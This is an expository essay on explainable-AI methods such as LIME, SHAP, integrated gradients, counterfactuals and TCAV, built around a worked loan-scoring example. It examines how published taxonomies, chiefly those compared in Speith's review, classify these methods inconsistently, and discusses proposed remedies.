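# Taxonomies of explainable-AI methods and the problem of comparing them

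## What explanation methods do and what a taxonomy of them classifies

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research develops methods for showing people why an AI model gave a particular output, or how the model works in general. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a research system for diagnosing blood infections, could already list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. A neural network instead computes its output from millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training procedure, and even its developers cannot tell from those numbers why it gave that output. People who still need reasons include a customer whose loan the bank refused, a doctor who has to act on a diagnosis, and a regulator who has to check that the model complies with the law.

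Researchers have responded with many explanation methods. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, or a model and one of its outputs, and returns information, called an explanation, meant to make the model or output understandable. To organize these methods, researchers have also published dozens of taxonomies, which sort them into named categories. The taxonomies differ in their categories, in what they call them, and in where they place individual methods. Much of this variation stems from what the methods compute, as a small example can show.

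### One loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a very simple model:

score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) + 3 × years employed

The bank approves an application when the score reaches 25. An applicant who earns €50,000 and has worked for two years scores 10 + 6 = 16, so the bank rejects her. The average applicant earns €60,000, has worked for five years and scores 12 + 15 = 27.

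One way to explain the rejection is to compare her with that average. Her income is one unit lower, which takes 2 points off her score. Her employment is three years shorter, which takes off 9. Together these contributions add up to −11, the gap between 16 and 27. This is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. It attributes most of the gap to her shorter employment.

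A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to change for the output to change. With five years of employment and the same income, the applicant would score 10 + 15 = 25 and get the loan.

Both explanations are local because they explain one output, not how the bank treats anyone else. Explaining that requires the coefficients. Each additional €10,000 of income adds 2 points and each year of employment adds 3, so a year of employment counts for as much as €15,000 of income. This explanation is global because it describes how the model behaves as a whole.

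People can understand a model with two coefficients without a special method. Explanation methods exist because people want the same kinds of information about models whose calculations no one can do by hand.

### How the main methods work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs nothing from the model except its outputs. The method makes many altered copies of one input, for example by deleting random words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It gives every copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, and then fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear one with a handful of features. The simple model is a surrogate: it imitates the complex model near one input, and people read it in its place. Formally, LIME picks the surrogate *g*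 that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where the first term measures how badly *g* matches the model *f* in the neighbourhood π of the input *x*, and the second measures how complicated *g* is. If the altered copies varied income and years around the rejected applicant, the surrogate would have slopes of 2 and 3, because the loan model is itself a linear one.

LIME is more useful for less transparent models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe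 limitations of LIME. If a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. An explanation made of image patches also cannot capture a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) starts from a problem in cooperative game theory, namely how to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. The payout is the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output. The share of feature *i*, out of the set *F* of all features, is its Shapley value:

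$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *f*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change from also learning feature *i*, and the fraction averages this change over every order of learning the features. For the rejected applicant, the expected score is 27 with nothing known, 25 with only her income known, 18 with only her years employed known, and 16 with both known. Learning her income changes the expected score from 27 to 25 if it comes first and from 18 to 16 if it comes second, an average of −2. Learning her years employed changes it from 27 to 18 or from 25 to 16, an average of −9. So the comparison with the average applicant was already a SHAP explanation, provided that income and years employed are independent in the population. If people with long careers also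 earn more, knowing one feature changes what to expect of the other.

The number of feature sets doubles with each new feature, so practical versions of SHAP approximate the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP works with any model and uses a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, with weights chosen so that the regression yields Shapley values. Deep SHAP is faster because it uses the layered structure of neural networks, but it works only with them.

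Gradient methods use slopes directly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from linear models, where the size of a weight shows how much its feature matters. An image classifier is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and a single backward pass computes all of them. Their sizes, displayed as a picture, form a saliency map. For the loan model, the derivatives are 2 and 3.

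A gradient only shows the effect of a small change, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At *x* = 2 its gradient is zero, although *x* accounts for the entire output. The bank's yes-or-no decision has the same defect in a cruder form, since it is flat everywhere except at a score of 25. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a chosen baseline input *x′* and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

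$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum to the difference between the two outputs. With the average applicant as the baseline, the method gives −2 and −9, the same as SHAP. With zero income and zero years as the baseline, it gives 10 and 6, which makes income look like the more important feature. Both answers are correct, but the first explains why the applicant scored lower than the average applicant, and the second explains where her 16 points came from. A reader who sees only the attributions can't tell which baseline was used.

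Counterfactual explanations avoid that ambiguity but introduce another. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them for people affected by automated decisions under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. An algorithm finds a counterfactual by searching for an input close to the original that leads to a different outcome. Computer scientists were already using such algorithms to fool image classifiers with tiny alterations.

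Ideally the change is as small as possible, but that requires a way to compare the sizes of changes. The rejected applicant would also reach 25 points with two years of employment and €95,000, or with four years and €65,000. The model does not determine whether three more years of work is a smaller change than €45,000 more income. A single counterfactual may also involve a change that the person cannot make. For these reasons, Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals.

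All of these methods explain outputs in terms of the model's inputs, but people often think in other terms. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which lets the user choose the concept. Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things (30 were enough in some of the experiments) and a set of random pictures. At each layer, the network turns a picture into a list of numbers, its activations. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The direction at right angles to the boundary between them is the concept activation vector, roughly the direction of "more striped". The method then computes, for each zebra picture, whether a small step in that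 direction raises the zebra score. If it does for 80 zebra pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used networks, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The score counts only how often the effect is positive, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores as high as one with a large positive effect on every picture.

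### The three common dimensions

A taxonomy usually sorts explanation methods along several dimensions at once. Each dimension is a question about the method, and the possible answers are its categories. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, found three dimensions that recur across recent taxonomies.

Stage distinguishes ante-hoc from post-hoc approaches. In an ante-hoc approach, developers build the model to be understandable, as with a small decision tree or the loan formula. In a post-hoc approach, a separate method explains an already trained model. Scope is whether the explanation is local or global. Applicability separates model-agnostic methods, which work with any model, from model-specific ones, which need a certain type of model or access to its internals.

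| Method | Explanation for the loan model | Stage | Scope | Applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the coefficients | 2 per €10,000, 3 per year | ante-hoc | global | does not arise |
| LIME | slopes of 2 and 3 near the applicant | post-hoc | local | model-agnostic |
| Kernel SHAP | −2 and −9 | post-hoc | local | model-agnostic |
| Saliency map | 2 and 3 | post-hoc | local | model-specific |
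| Integrated gradients from the average applicant | −2 and −9 | post-hoc | local | model-specific |
| Counterfactual | five years employed | post-hoc | local | model-agnostic |
| TCAV | none, as the model has no inner layers | post-hoc | global | model-specific |

Methods do not always fit the table's categories neatly. "SHAP" without further detail belongs in two rows, because Deep SHAP is model-specific. Whether a model is ante-hoc explainable depends on its size as well as its design. Speith points out that a very large decision tree may be incomprehensible as a whole, even though its path to any single decision is easy to follow. Scope also depends on how a method is used. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a way to pick a set of representative LIME explanations that together give a picture of the whole model. Most taxonomies class LIME as local, but one of the ten examined in Søgaard's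 *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists it as both local and global.

The three dimensions capture little of what an explanation contains. LIME, Kernel SHAP and counterfactuals get identical labels in all three columns, but they return different things. LIME returns the slopes of a local linear approximation, Kernel SHAP divides the gap between the prediction and a baseline among the features, and counterfactuals give changes to the input that would change the prediction.

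### Methods, explanations, properties and needs

Besides methods such as SHAP, people also classify explanations, their properties and the need for them under the heading of explainability. The bank's letter telling the applicant that her short employment lowered her score by nine points is an explanation given by a system. Its properties include whether the nine points accurately reflect the model and whether the letter is short enough to read. The applicant's wish to know what she could do differently is a need for explanation, which exists whether or not the bank writes the letter.

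Each of these has its own taxonomies. For explanations given by applications, Tsakalakis and colleagues have proposed a scheme whose dimensions include the source, trigger, content, scope and recipient of an explanation. For properties, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) has a table with entries such as correctness (how faithful the explanation is to the model) and compactness (how large it is). There are so many lists of the properties a good explanation should have that comparing them is also a problem. The different kinds of taxonomy also overlap. Fresz and colleagues count "coverage", whether to explain one prediction or the entire model, as a property, while most taxonomies of methods treat it as a dimension of methods.

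Needs have received the least attention. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider, 2026), published in November 2026, presents the most recent taxonomy of them. It defines an explanation need as a gap in knowledge about some aspect of a software system that a user wants to understand. Users can express a need as a direct question or show it through confusion or surprise. Of the 4,495 app store reviews studied, 2,185 contained at least one need and 786 contained more than one, for a total of 3,298 needs.

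Two researchers first sorted these into a single hierarchy. It did not work well, because a complaint about a search bar that moved after an update is about the update and about the user interface at once. A version with time at the top of the hierarchy just gave one of these aspects priority over the rest. The final taxonomy gives each need one label on each of four dimensions:

- Time Aspect: future plans, problems caused by an update, or absent.
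- Unexpected System Behavior & Bugs: worse performance, lost data, an incorrect result, or absent.
- Software Feature: a request for a feature, a change to one, confusion about one, or absent.
- System Aspect: the subject of the need, either internal (such as login, permissions or the feed) or external (hardware, business decisions, customer support).

The question "Why was the offline mode removed after the latest update?" concerns an update, reports no bug and refers to a changed feature. It would probably count as "development rationale" under System Aspect, since the user wants the reason for a decision.

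A fair test of such a scheme is how well other people can apply it, and the results are mixed. Two raters independently labelled 104 reviews with an early version and agreed on 314 of 416 labels, or 75%. They agreed on all four labels for only 35 reviews. Agreement was 97% for Time, but only 63% for System Aspect and 64% for Software Feature. Obaidi and colleagues then sharpened the definitions and merged the categories that the raters had confused. Three other raters later used the revised scheme on a separate set of 5,004 reviews. "Feature confusion" remained hard to apply, with agreement of 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for advertisements. The two rounds used different raters, reviews and versions of the scheme, so these figures do not measure how much the revision helped.

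Obaidi and colleagues say that taxonomies of XAI methods distinguish ways of explaining models and decisions, whereas their own work classifies the aspects of software that users want to understand. In one of their examples, a user wants to know why the subscription price went up. No attribution or counterfactual can answer that, because the company's management made the decision, not a model. Even for software that does contain AI, a bank or an app developer who starts from a list of methods could cover every category on it and still miss much of what users ask.

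### What a taxonomy is for, and how it can fail

At its most modest, a taxonomy gives an overview of a field too large to read. More ambitiously, it can help people choose an explanation method. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, arranges its taxonomy as a decision tree for this purpose and applies it to a bank. A loan officer who wants to check an approval follows the branches for a local, post-hoc explanation in the form of examples and arrives at a method that retrieves similar applicants. A rejected applicant follows the same branches until the last one, because she needs an explanation based on features instead of examples. An executive who cares about the model's overall behavior follows the global branch to a surrogate for the whole model.

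The same tree can reveal gaps. It accompanies a software toolkit of eight methods, and a question mark on a leaf shows that the toolkit has no method for that category. The mark is a reason to look further, since the literature may still contain such a method. Arya and colleagues include in the tree several well-known families of methods that their toolkit lacks.

Søgaard expects something more demanding, namely results about entire classes of methods. If every method in one class has some property and no method in another class has it, one can ask whether this is an accident or a necessity. Lundberg and Lee had already supplied an example. They defined a class of methods whose explanation is a sum of one number per feature, and showed that LIME and five other existing methods belong to it. Then they proved that, once it is fixed what a "missing" feature means, only Shapley values meet three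 conditions within this class:

- The numbers add up to the model's output.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- A feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

LIME with its original settings must therefore violate the first or the third condition, which can be shown without an experiment.

Such proofs apply only to the class of methods they cover. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a different class, methods that add up gradients along a single path from a baseline, and proved that only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable features alike. The two uniqueness theorems therefore favor different methods. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues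 concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

Søgaard also names flaws that a taxonomy can have. A taxonomy is redundant when a method's category on one dimension can already be inferred from its category on another. The common dimensions have this flaw because a model-agnostic method is always post-hoc. A taxonomy is incomplete when some methods fit none of its categories. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that counterfactuals lay outside all earlier taxonomies of explanations, which described ways of conveying a model's internal logic. Arya and colleagues filled this gap two years later by putting counterfactuals on the same leaf as saliency maps, LIME and SHAP. But because these methods share a leaf, the taxonomy does not help the rejected applicant choose between an attribution ("−9 for employment") and a counterfactual ("five years would do"), even though only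 the counterfactual tells her what to aim for.

A taxonomy is inconsistent when its categories are based on different criteria, so that one method fits two categories or its place depends on who classifies it. For example, LIME fits a surrogate model and reads feature attributions off it, so it belongs in both categories of a taxonomy that lists "surrogate model" and "feature attribution" as alternatives. This overlap matters little to a newcomer who wants an overview, but someone counting the methods of each kind will get a wrong total. A claim that surrogate methods have some property that attribution methods lack is also false if one method is both.

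## Speith's review of eleven taxonomies

LIME and other well-known methods appear under different headings in different published taxonomies. Speith documented this by comparing eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose, contain or cite a taxonomy of explanation methods. He knew of six such papers from 2021 alone. He picked papers he considered representative instead of searching the literature systematically, so his review shows how taxonomies come to conflict but not how often.

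### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith sorted the papers by what their main categories describe. In one paper the categories describe how a method extracts information from the model, and in another they describe what kind of explanation it produces. Five papers use several separate dimensions, such as stage and scope. The remaining four mix these principles. Speith thinks each approach suits a different reader.

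| Approach | Main categories | Papers | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | local perturbations, leveraging structure, meta-explanation, architecture modification, examples | 1 | people who develop new methods |
| Result-based | feature importance, surrogate models, examples | 1 | people who choose a method for an application |
| Conceptual | stage, applicability, scope and further dimensions | 5 | people who want a solid overview, including those in interdisciplinary research |
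| Mixed | stage and applicability, then simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation, local explanation | 4 | newcomers |

The functioning-based approach comes mainly from Samek and Müller's *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Some methods perturb the input slightly and record how the output changes. Others use the structure of a particular type of model, for example by passing a score backwards through the layers of a neural network. Meta-explanation methods combine explanations produced by other methods. Speith added two categories from one of the mixed papers, methods that simplify a model by changing its architecture and methods that extract examples. He dropped Samek and Müller's separate category for surrogates because he regards a surrogate as a result. None of the eleven papers therefore contains the scheme in the table. He recommends the scheme to people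 who want to invent methods because it shows which working principles already exist.

For the result-based approach, Speith relies on McDermid, Jia and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021), a paper meant to help regulators, safety engineers and others decide which methods to use or require. The paper divides methods for explaining single outputs of complex models into feature-importance and example-based ones. In one of its cases, two neural networks predicted whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. DeepLIFT, a feature-importance method for neural networks, assigned age and gender almost no importance in the first network and noticeably more in the second. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since ignoring such characteristics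 rarely removes the risk of bias. A regulator could still use the difference to decide what to ask about.

The conceptual approach is the most flexible, because anyone can add a dimension for a special purpose. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, added the format of the explanation, which can be numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed. Format is independent of content, so the rejected loan applicant's −9 for short employment could be a number in a table, a bar in a chart or a sentence in a letter. Vilone and Longo consider numbers better suited to experts than to laypeople.

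Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, went much further. They propose that every explanation method should come with a fact sheet, and their template has 36 entries in five groups:

- Functional (9 entries): what the method works on, including its stage, scope and applicability, its computing cost and the data types it accepts.
- Operational (10): how people use it, for example whether they can ask follow-up questions and how much they need to know beforehand.
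- Usability (11): qualities of the explanation for its recipient, such as truthfulness to the model and brevity.
- Safety (4): what the explanation gives away, and whether repeated runs agree.
- Validation (2): user studies and synthetic experiments.

They also add a middle category to two of the common dimensions. "Cohort" explanations, which cover a subgroup, fall between local and global ones, and methods for a whole family of models fall between model-agnostic and model-specific ones.

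The safety entries cover matters that the usual dimensions miss. Sokol and Flach want developers to consider how many explanations someone would need to copy or game a model. Two are enough for the bank's loan formula if the rejected applicant knows that it is linear. If she learns that she would just have succeeded with €50,000 and five years of employment, or with €95,000 and two years, she has two points on the line that separates approval from rejection, and can work out the bank's decision for any applicant.

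Speith objects that nobody can keep track of so many dimensions, so the taxonomy fails to provide an overview. He concedes that Sokol and Flach meant to list the attributes of methods rather than build a taxonomy in the strict sense. A fact sheet is more useful for examining one method than for surveying hundreds.

### One survey with two taxonomies

One of the mixed papers, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), surveys about 400 publications. It sorts those on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in two ways.

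The first taxonomy separates models that people can understand directly from post-hoc methods. It divides the post-hoc methods by whether they work on any model or only on a particular type, and then by the type of explanation they give. The second taxonomy, which extends an earlier scheme by other researchers, covers only deep learning and has three branches. One contains methods that explain a network's processing, that is, why a particular input leads to a particular output. Another contains methods that explain its representations, that is, what information the network contains. The third contains networks designed to be easier to interpret.

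Four methods show what happens when the scheme changes:

| Method | First taxonomy | Second taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | feature relevance, for image networks | processing, salience mapping |
| Relevance propagation for text | feature relevance, for networks that read sequences | processing, salience mapping |
| Rule extraction | simplification, for multi-layer networks | processing, decision trees |
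| TCAV | simplification, for multi-layer networks | representation, representation vectors |

The first taxonomy puts saliency maps and relevance propagation in different categories because it divides methods by type of network. The second does not use network type, and groups them together as ways of marking the important parts of an input. Rule extraction and TCAV share a category in the first taxonomy but not in the second, because extracted rules imitate the path from input to output, while TCAV examines the activations inside the network.

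TCAV was an odd fit for "simplification", which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define as building a whole new, less complex system from the trained model. TCAV does train a small linear classifier, but only to find the direction of a concept such as "striped", and nobody studies that classifier in place of the network. The second taxonomy corrects this. For the other three methods, neither taxonomy is more accurate, since they sort by different dimensions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues see a practical benefit in having both. Someone looking for the cause of a network's failure can choose a method according to whether she needs to trace the computation or see what the network has stored, much as programmers do when they debug ordinary software.

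The other mixed papers use similar categories but disagree about where they apply. Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, list visual and local explanations only under model-agnostic methods. Speith sees no basis for this. A saliency map is a counterexample because it is visual and explains a single image, but needs the network's gradients.

### Seven methods in five taxonomies

Speith then looked up how five of the papers classify seven popular methods. The table below gives his findings, with a dash where a paper does not classify the method. One of these methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), distributes a network's output backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

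| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model | simplification | perturbation-based feature importance | surrogates | mixed |
| SHAP | feature-oriented | feature relevance | perturbation-based feature importance | – | numerical |
| DeepLIFT | – | feature relevance | perturbation-based feature importance | leveraging structure | visual |
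| Integrated gradients | – | feature relevance | gradient-based feature importance | local perturbations | visual |
| LRP | pixel-based | – | – | leveraging structure | visual |
| Counterfactuals | – | local explanation | example-based | – | – |
| TCAV | concept model | – | – | meta-explanation | numerical |

No row has the same label throughout, but the reasons differ.

The five papers label LIME as a surrogate, simplification or feature importance method, and all these labels are correct. "Surrogate" and "simplification" are two names for the same category. "Feature importance" belongs to another dimension, since it describes what people learn from the fitted surrogate. The papers therefore do not disagree about LIME, and their differences over SHAP are not real disagreements either.

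In Speith's table, McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based, while Samek and Müller do the reverse. The table seems to be wrong about how McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT. They discuss it among the gradient-based methods, right after integrated gradients, and never call it perturbation-based. They also report that it closely approximates integrated gradients in most situations.

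The other half depends on how broadly a category is defined. Samek and Müller include methods that use gradient information among the local perturbations, which makes sense because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change in the input. They reserve "leveraging structure" for methods that propagate scores through the layers. Speith uses the label more broadly and gives examining gradients as a typical case. His description would put integrated gradients under "leveraging structure", where Samek and Müller put DeepLIFT.

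The mathematics does not settle where the boundary should be. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* lists both methods as gradient-based and gives a formula for DeepLIFT that resembles the one for integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{DeepLIFT}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial^{g} f(x)}{\partial x_i},\qquad g(z)=\frac{h(z)-h(z')}{z-z'}$$

Here *x′* is again the baseline. The symbol ∂ᵍ stands for an ordinary derivative, except that the slope of each neuron's activation function *h* is replaced by *g*, the change in *h*'s output divided by the change in its input between the baseline and the actual value. Take the earlier function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) at *x* = 2, with a baseline of 0. For integrated gradients, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. DeepLIFT uses only the two endpoints. Between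 them, max(0, 1 − *x*) falls from 1 to 0 while the quantity inside it falls from 1 to −1, so the slope is again ½. Both methods multiply this slope by the change in *x*, which is 2, and attribute 1 to the feature. In networks with several layers the results can differ, because integrated gradients averages the product of the layers' slopes while DeepLIFT multiplies their separate averages.

This relationship is typical. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that earlier work has shown that propagation-based methods turn into gradient-based ones for certain parameter choices. Classifying DeepLIFT as a gradient method or a structural one is therefore a matter of convention, and a taxonomy can use either classification if it states its convention.

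Belle and Papantonis classify counterfactuals as a "local explanation", while McDermid and colleagues classify them as "example-based". These labels are compatible because the first describes the scope of an explanation and the second describes the kind of result. McDermid and colleagues write that example-based methods normally give local explanations. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, however, list counterfactuals under feature relevance, as does Speith in his own scheme. That label conflicts with "example-based" because both describe the kind of result. The counterfactual for the rejected applicant is an example because it describes a hypothetical person with €50,000 and five years of employment who gets the loan. It also singles out the feature that made the difference. But Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define feature relevance methods as ones that compute a score for each variable, and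 a counterfactual contains no scores. By that definition, "example-based" is the better label.

Angelov and colleagues classify **TCAV** as a "concept model", while Samek and Müller classify it as a "meta-explanation". The labels differ mostly because, again, they describe different dimensions. The first describes the terms in which TCAV explains a model, and the second describes its ability to go beyond single outputs, such as by reporting for how many of a hundred zebra pictures the model responds to stripes. But Speith defines meta-explanation more narrowly than Samek and Müller do, requiring a method to work on explanations from other methods. TCAV works directly on the network's activations and gradients, so it does not fit his definition, even though his table lists it in that category.

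Most of the conflicts in the table arise because the taxonomies use different names or different dimensions. The clearest disagreement over a method is about what kind of explanation a counterfactual is.

### What Speith objects to

Speith's general complaints after comparing the taxonomies are misleading names, a lack of agreement on the important categories, and inconsistent placement of individual methods.

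Some variation in names does little harm, since most readers can guess that "feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance" mean much the same. "Simplification" is more misleading. It means building a second, simpler model, but a newcomer may think it means simplifying the original, which is what architecture modification does. Speith also dislikes "transparent" as a synonym for ante-hoc explainable. A neural network is transparent in one sense if everyone can inspect all its weights, but hardly anyone could understand it by inspecting them.

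Speith compared the categories of five of the taxonomies. Only feature importance has a counterpart in all five, and the match in Samek and Müller's is loose. Seven categories, including "human-centric methods" and "textual explanations", occur in just one taxonomy each. Speith accepts that papers with different aims need different categories, but he would expect them to differ in the details and agree on the main divisions.

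Speith's sharpest criticism is of mixed taxonomies that present overlapping categories as if they were mutually exclusive. A diagram that puts simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side suggests that each method belongs in only one of them. LIME plausibly belongs in all four, because it builds a simpler model, scores features, can display the scores on an image and explains one output. Speith credits only Minh and colleagues with admitting such overlaps. This is a little unfair to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who explicitly say that LIME counts as both simplification and local explanation, and that many methods fit several branches depending on how one looks at them. Their diagrams, however, don't show these overlaps.

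This criticism fits poorly with his advice to newcomers. He recommends the mixed approach to them because it combines the main distinctions and the papers that use it describe many methods, but newcomers are the readers least able to recognize a misleading diagram. His reasons for matching each approach to a type of reader are plausible, but he did not test the matches on readers.

The other approaches also have weaknesses. A taxonomy based only on functioning does not show whether a perturbation method will return feature scores or a surrogate, and one based only on results does not show how a method produced a surrogate. The core dimensions of the conceptual approach are technical, but a psychologist may care more about which explanations people find easy to understand.

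### A combined taxonomy

Speith's first remedy is to add two dimensions, functioning and result, to the conceptual approach. He also adopts Vilone and Longo's output formats and adds two more: arguments, which present the reasons for and against a decision, and models, for methods that return a model without further processing. LIME would fit into this scheme as follows.

| Dimension | Categories | LIME |
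|---|---|---|
| Stage | ante-hoc, post-hoc | post-hoc |
| Applicability (post-hoc methods only) | model-agnostic, model-specific | model-agnostic |
| Scope | local, global | local |
| Functioning | perturbations, leveraging structure, architecture modification, meta-explanation | perturbations |
| Result | surrogate model, feature relevance, examples | surrogate model and feature relevance |
| Output format | numerical, rules, textual, visual, mixed, arguments, model | mixed |
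| Other | problem type, input data and so on | classification and regression; text, images and tables |

This is an improvement because labels that looked like alternatives now sit in separate rows, or together in one row where Speith allows more than one answer. The scheme also avoids the redundancy between applicability and stage, since it asks about applicability only for post-hoc methods.

It is worse at telling methods apart. The common dimensions fail to separate Kernel SHAP from counterfactuals. The functioning dimension does not separate them either, because both can work by altering the input. The result dimension also fails if, as Speith says, counterfactuals produce feature relevance. Only the output format could still distinguish them. Speith notices a similar problem with counterfactuals and TCAV, which also share the result "feature relevance". He suggests subcategories by type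 of feature, since counterfactuals use the model's own inputs and TCAV uses concepts that the user defines. These subcategories would separate counterfactuals from TCAV but not from Kernel SHAP.

Speith suggests adding a dimension for how faithfully an explanation represents the model. He argues that model-specific methods tend to be more faithful because they use the model's internals, and that faithfulness matters more when more is at stake in a decision. But faithfulness is a matter of degree, and it has to be measured before anyone can use it to classify methods.

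The combined taxonomy adds one more to the many that exist, and it isn't the only attempt to unite the others. Schwalbe and Finzel, for example, merged more than fifty surveys. Speith admits that another taxonomy, however comprehensive, may not solve every problem. But unlike an ordinary competitor, his can be used as a dictionary. Someone who reads "simplification" in one paper and "feature importance" in another can find both in the result row and see that they are compatible. Using the taxonomy this way doesn't settle whether a counterfactual is an example, though. Speith had to choose an answer, and people who prefer the classification by McDermid and colleagues have no reason to adopt his.

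### A database and a decision tree

For these reasons Speith proposes two more tools. One is a public database of explanation methods that users can search and sort by the dimensions of the combined taxonomy. A psychologist could, for example, search for all methods that show feature relevance visually and compare the results. He regards Sokol and Flach's fact sheets as a first step because they already describe methods in a uniform way.

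Filling the database would take a lot of work because someone has to classify hundreds of methods. Errors are easy to make even with seven, as the apparent slip over DeepLIFT shows. Speith did not test whether different people would classify the same method alike under his scheme. As precautions, Sokol and Flach recommend dating and versioning each fact sheet and marking whether an entry describes the algorithm in theory or a particular implementation, because an implementation can lose properties that the algorithm has in theory.

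The other tool is a decision tree that leads people to a suitable method. Its model is the tree that Arya and colleagues built for AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), their software toolkit. A user of that tree makes up to five choices:

1. Is one fixed explanation enough, or should the recipient be able to ask for more?
2. Should the explanation be about the data or the model?
3. If it is about the model, should it cover one output or the model's overall behavior?
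4. Should it come from a separate post-hoc method or from the model itself?
5. For a post-hoc method, what form should it take? For a single output the options are similar cases or features, and for the whole model they are a surrogate or a visualization.

A small change in circumstances can lead to a different leaf. If the bank's loan officers had written down their reasons for past decisions, the bank could train a model that predicts both a decision and a reason. A loan officer checking a new decision would then choose "from the model itself" at the fourth step and get an explanation in the language her colleagues use. A method from one leaf can also serve the purpose of another. An executive who wants a surrogate for the whole model can use a rule-learning method from the leaf for directly interpretable models, by training it on the complex model's outputs instead of the original data.

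Like Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Arya and colleagues ended up with two schemes. They organized their software by the steps of building a model, not by the tree. The software also separates black-box methods, which generally need only the model's outputs, from white-box methods, which need its internals. The tree does not include this distinction. A loan applicant does not care about it, but a programmer has to know whether a method will work with her model.

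Speith would relax the structure of the tree by letting a question recur on several branches, so that people with different purposes can arrive at the same method. Arya and colleagues wanted a genuine taxonomy, in which no question comes up twice. The first question in Speith's tree might be whether the AI system already exists and needs an explanation component, or whether the developers can still design it to be explainable. He also imagines separate trees for different audiences, including one for people outside computer science and one for life-and-death decisions, where post-hoc methods may be unacceptable.

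It is unclear whether anyone has since built the database or the broader tree he describes. AIX360 shows that a tree can work on a small scale, with eight methods. A tree covering the whole field would need constant updating, because every new method has to be placed in it and some will require a new question.

### Should there be only one taxonomy?

Speith does not want his own taxonomy to replace all others. He appeals to explanatory pluralism, the position in the philosophy of science that one phenomenon can have several legitimate explanations. A neurologist and a psychologist, for instance, can both correctly explain the same lapse of memory. Likewise, a taxonomy by functioning and a taxonomy by result can both classify LIME correctly and serve different people. Speith concedes that this defense depends on treating taxonomies leniently. If a taxonomy were meant as an ontology, a strict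 inventory of the kinds of things that exist, discrepancies like those he found would defeat its purpose.

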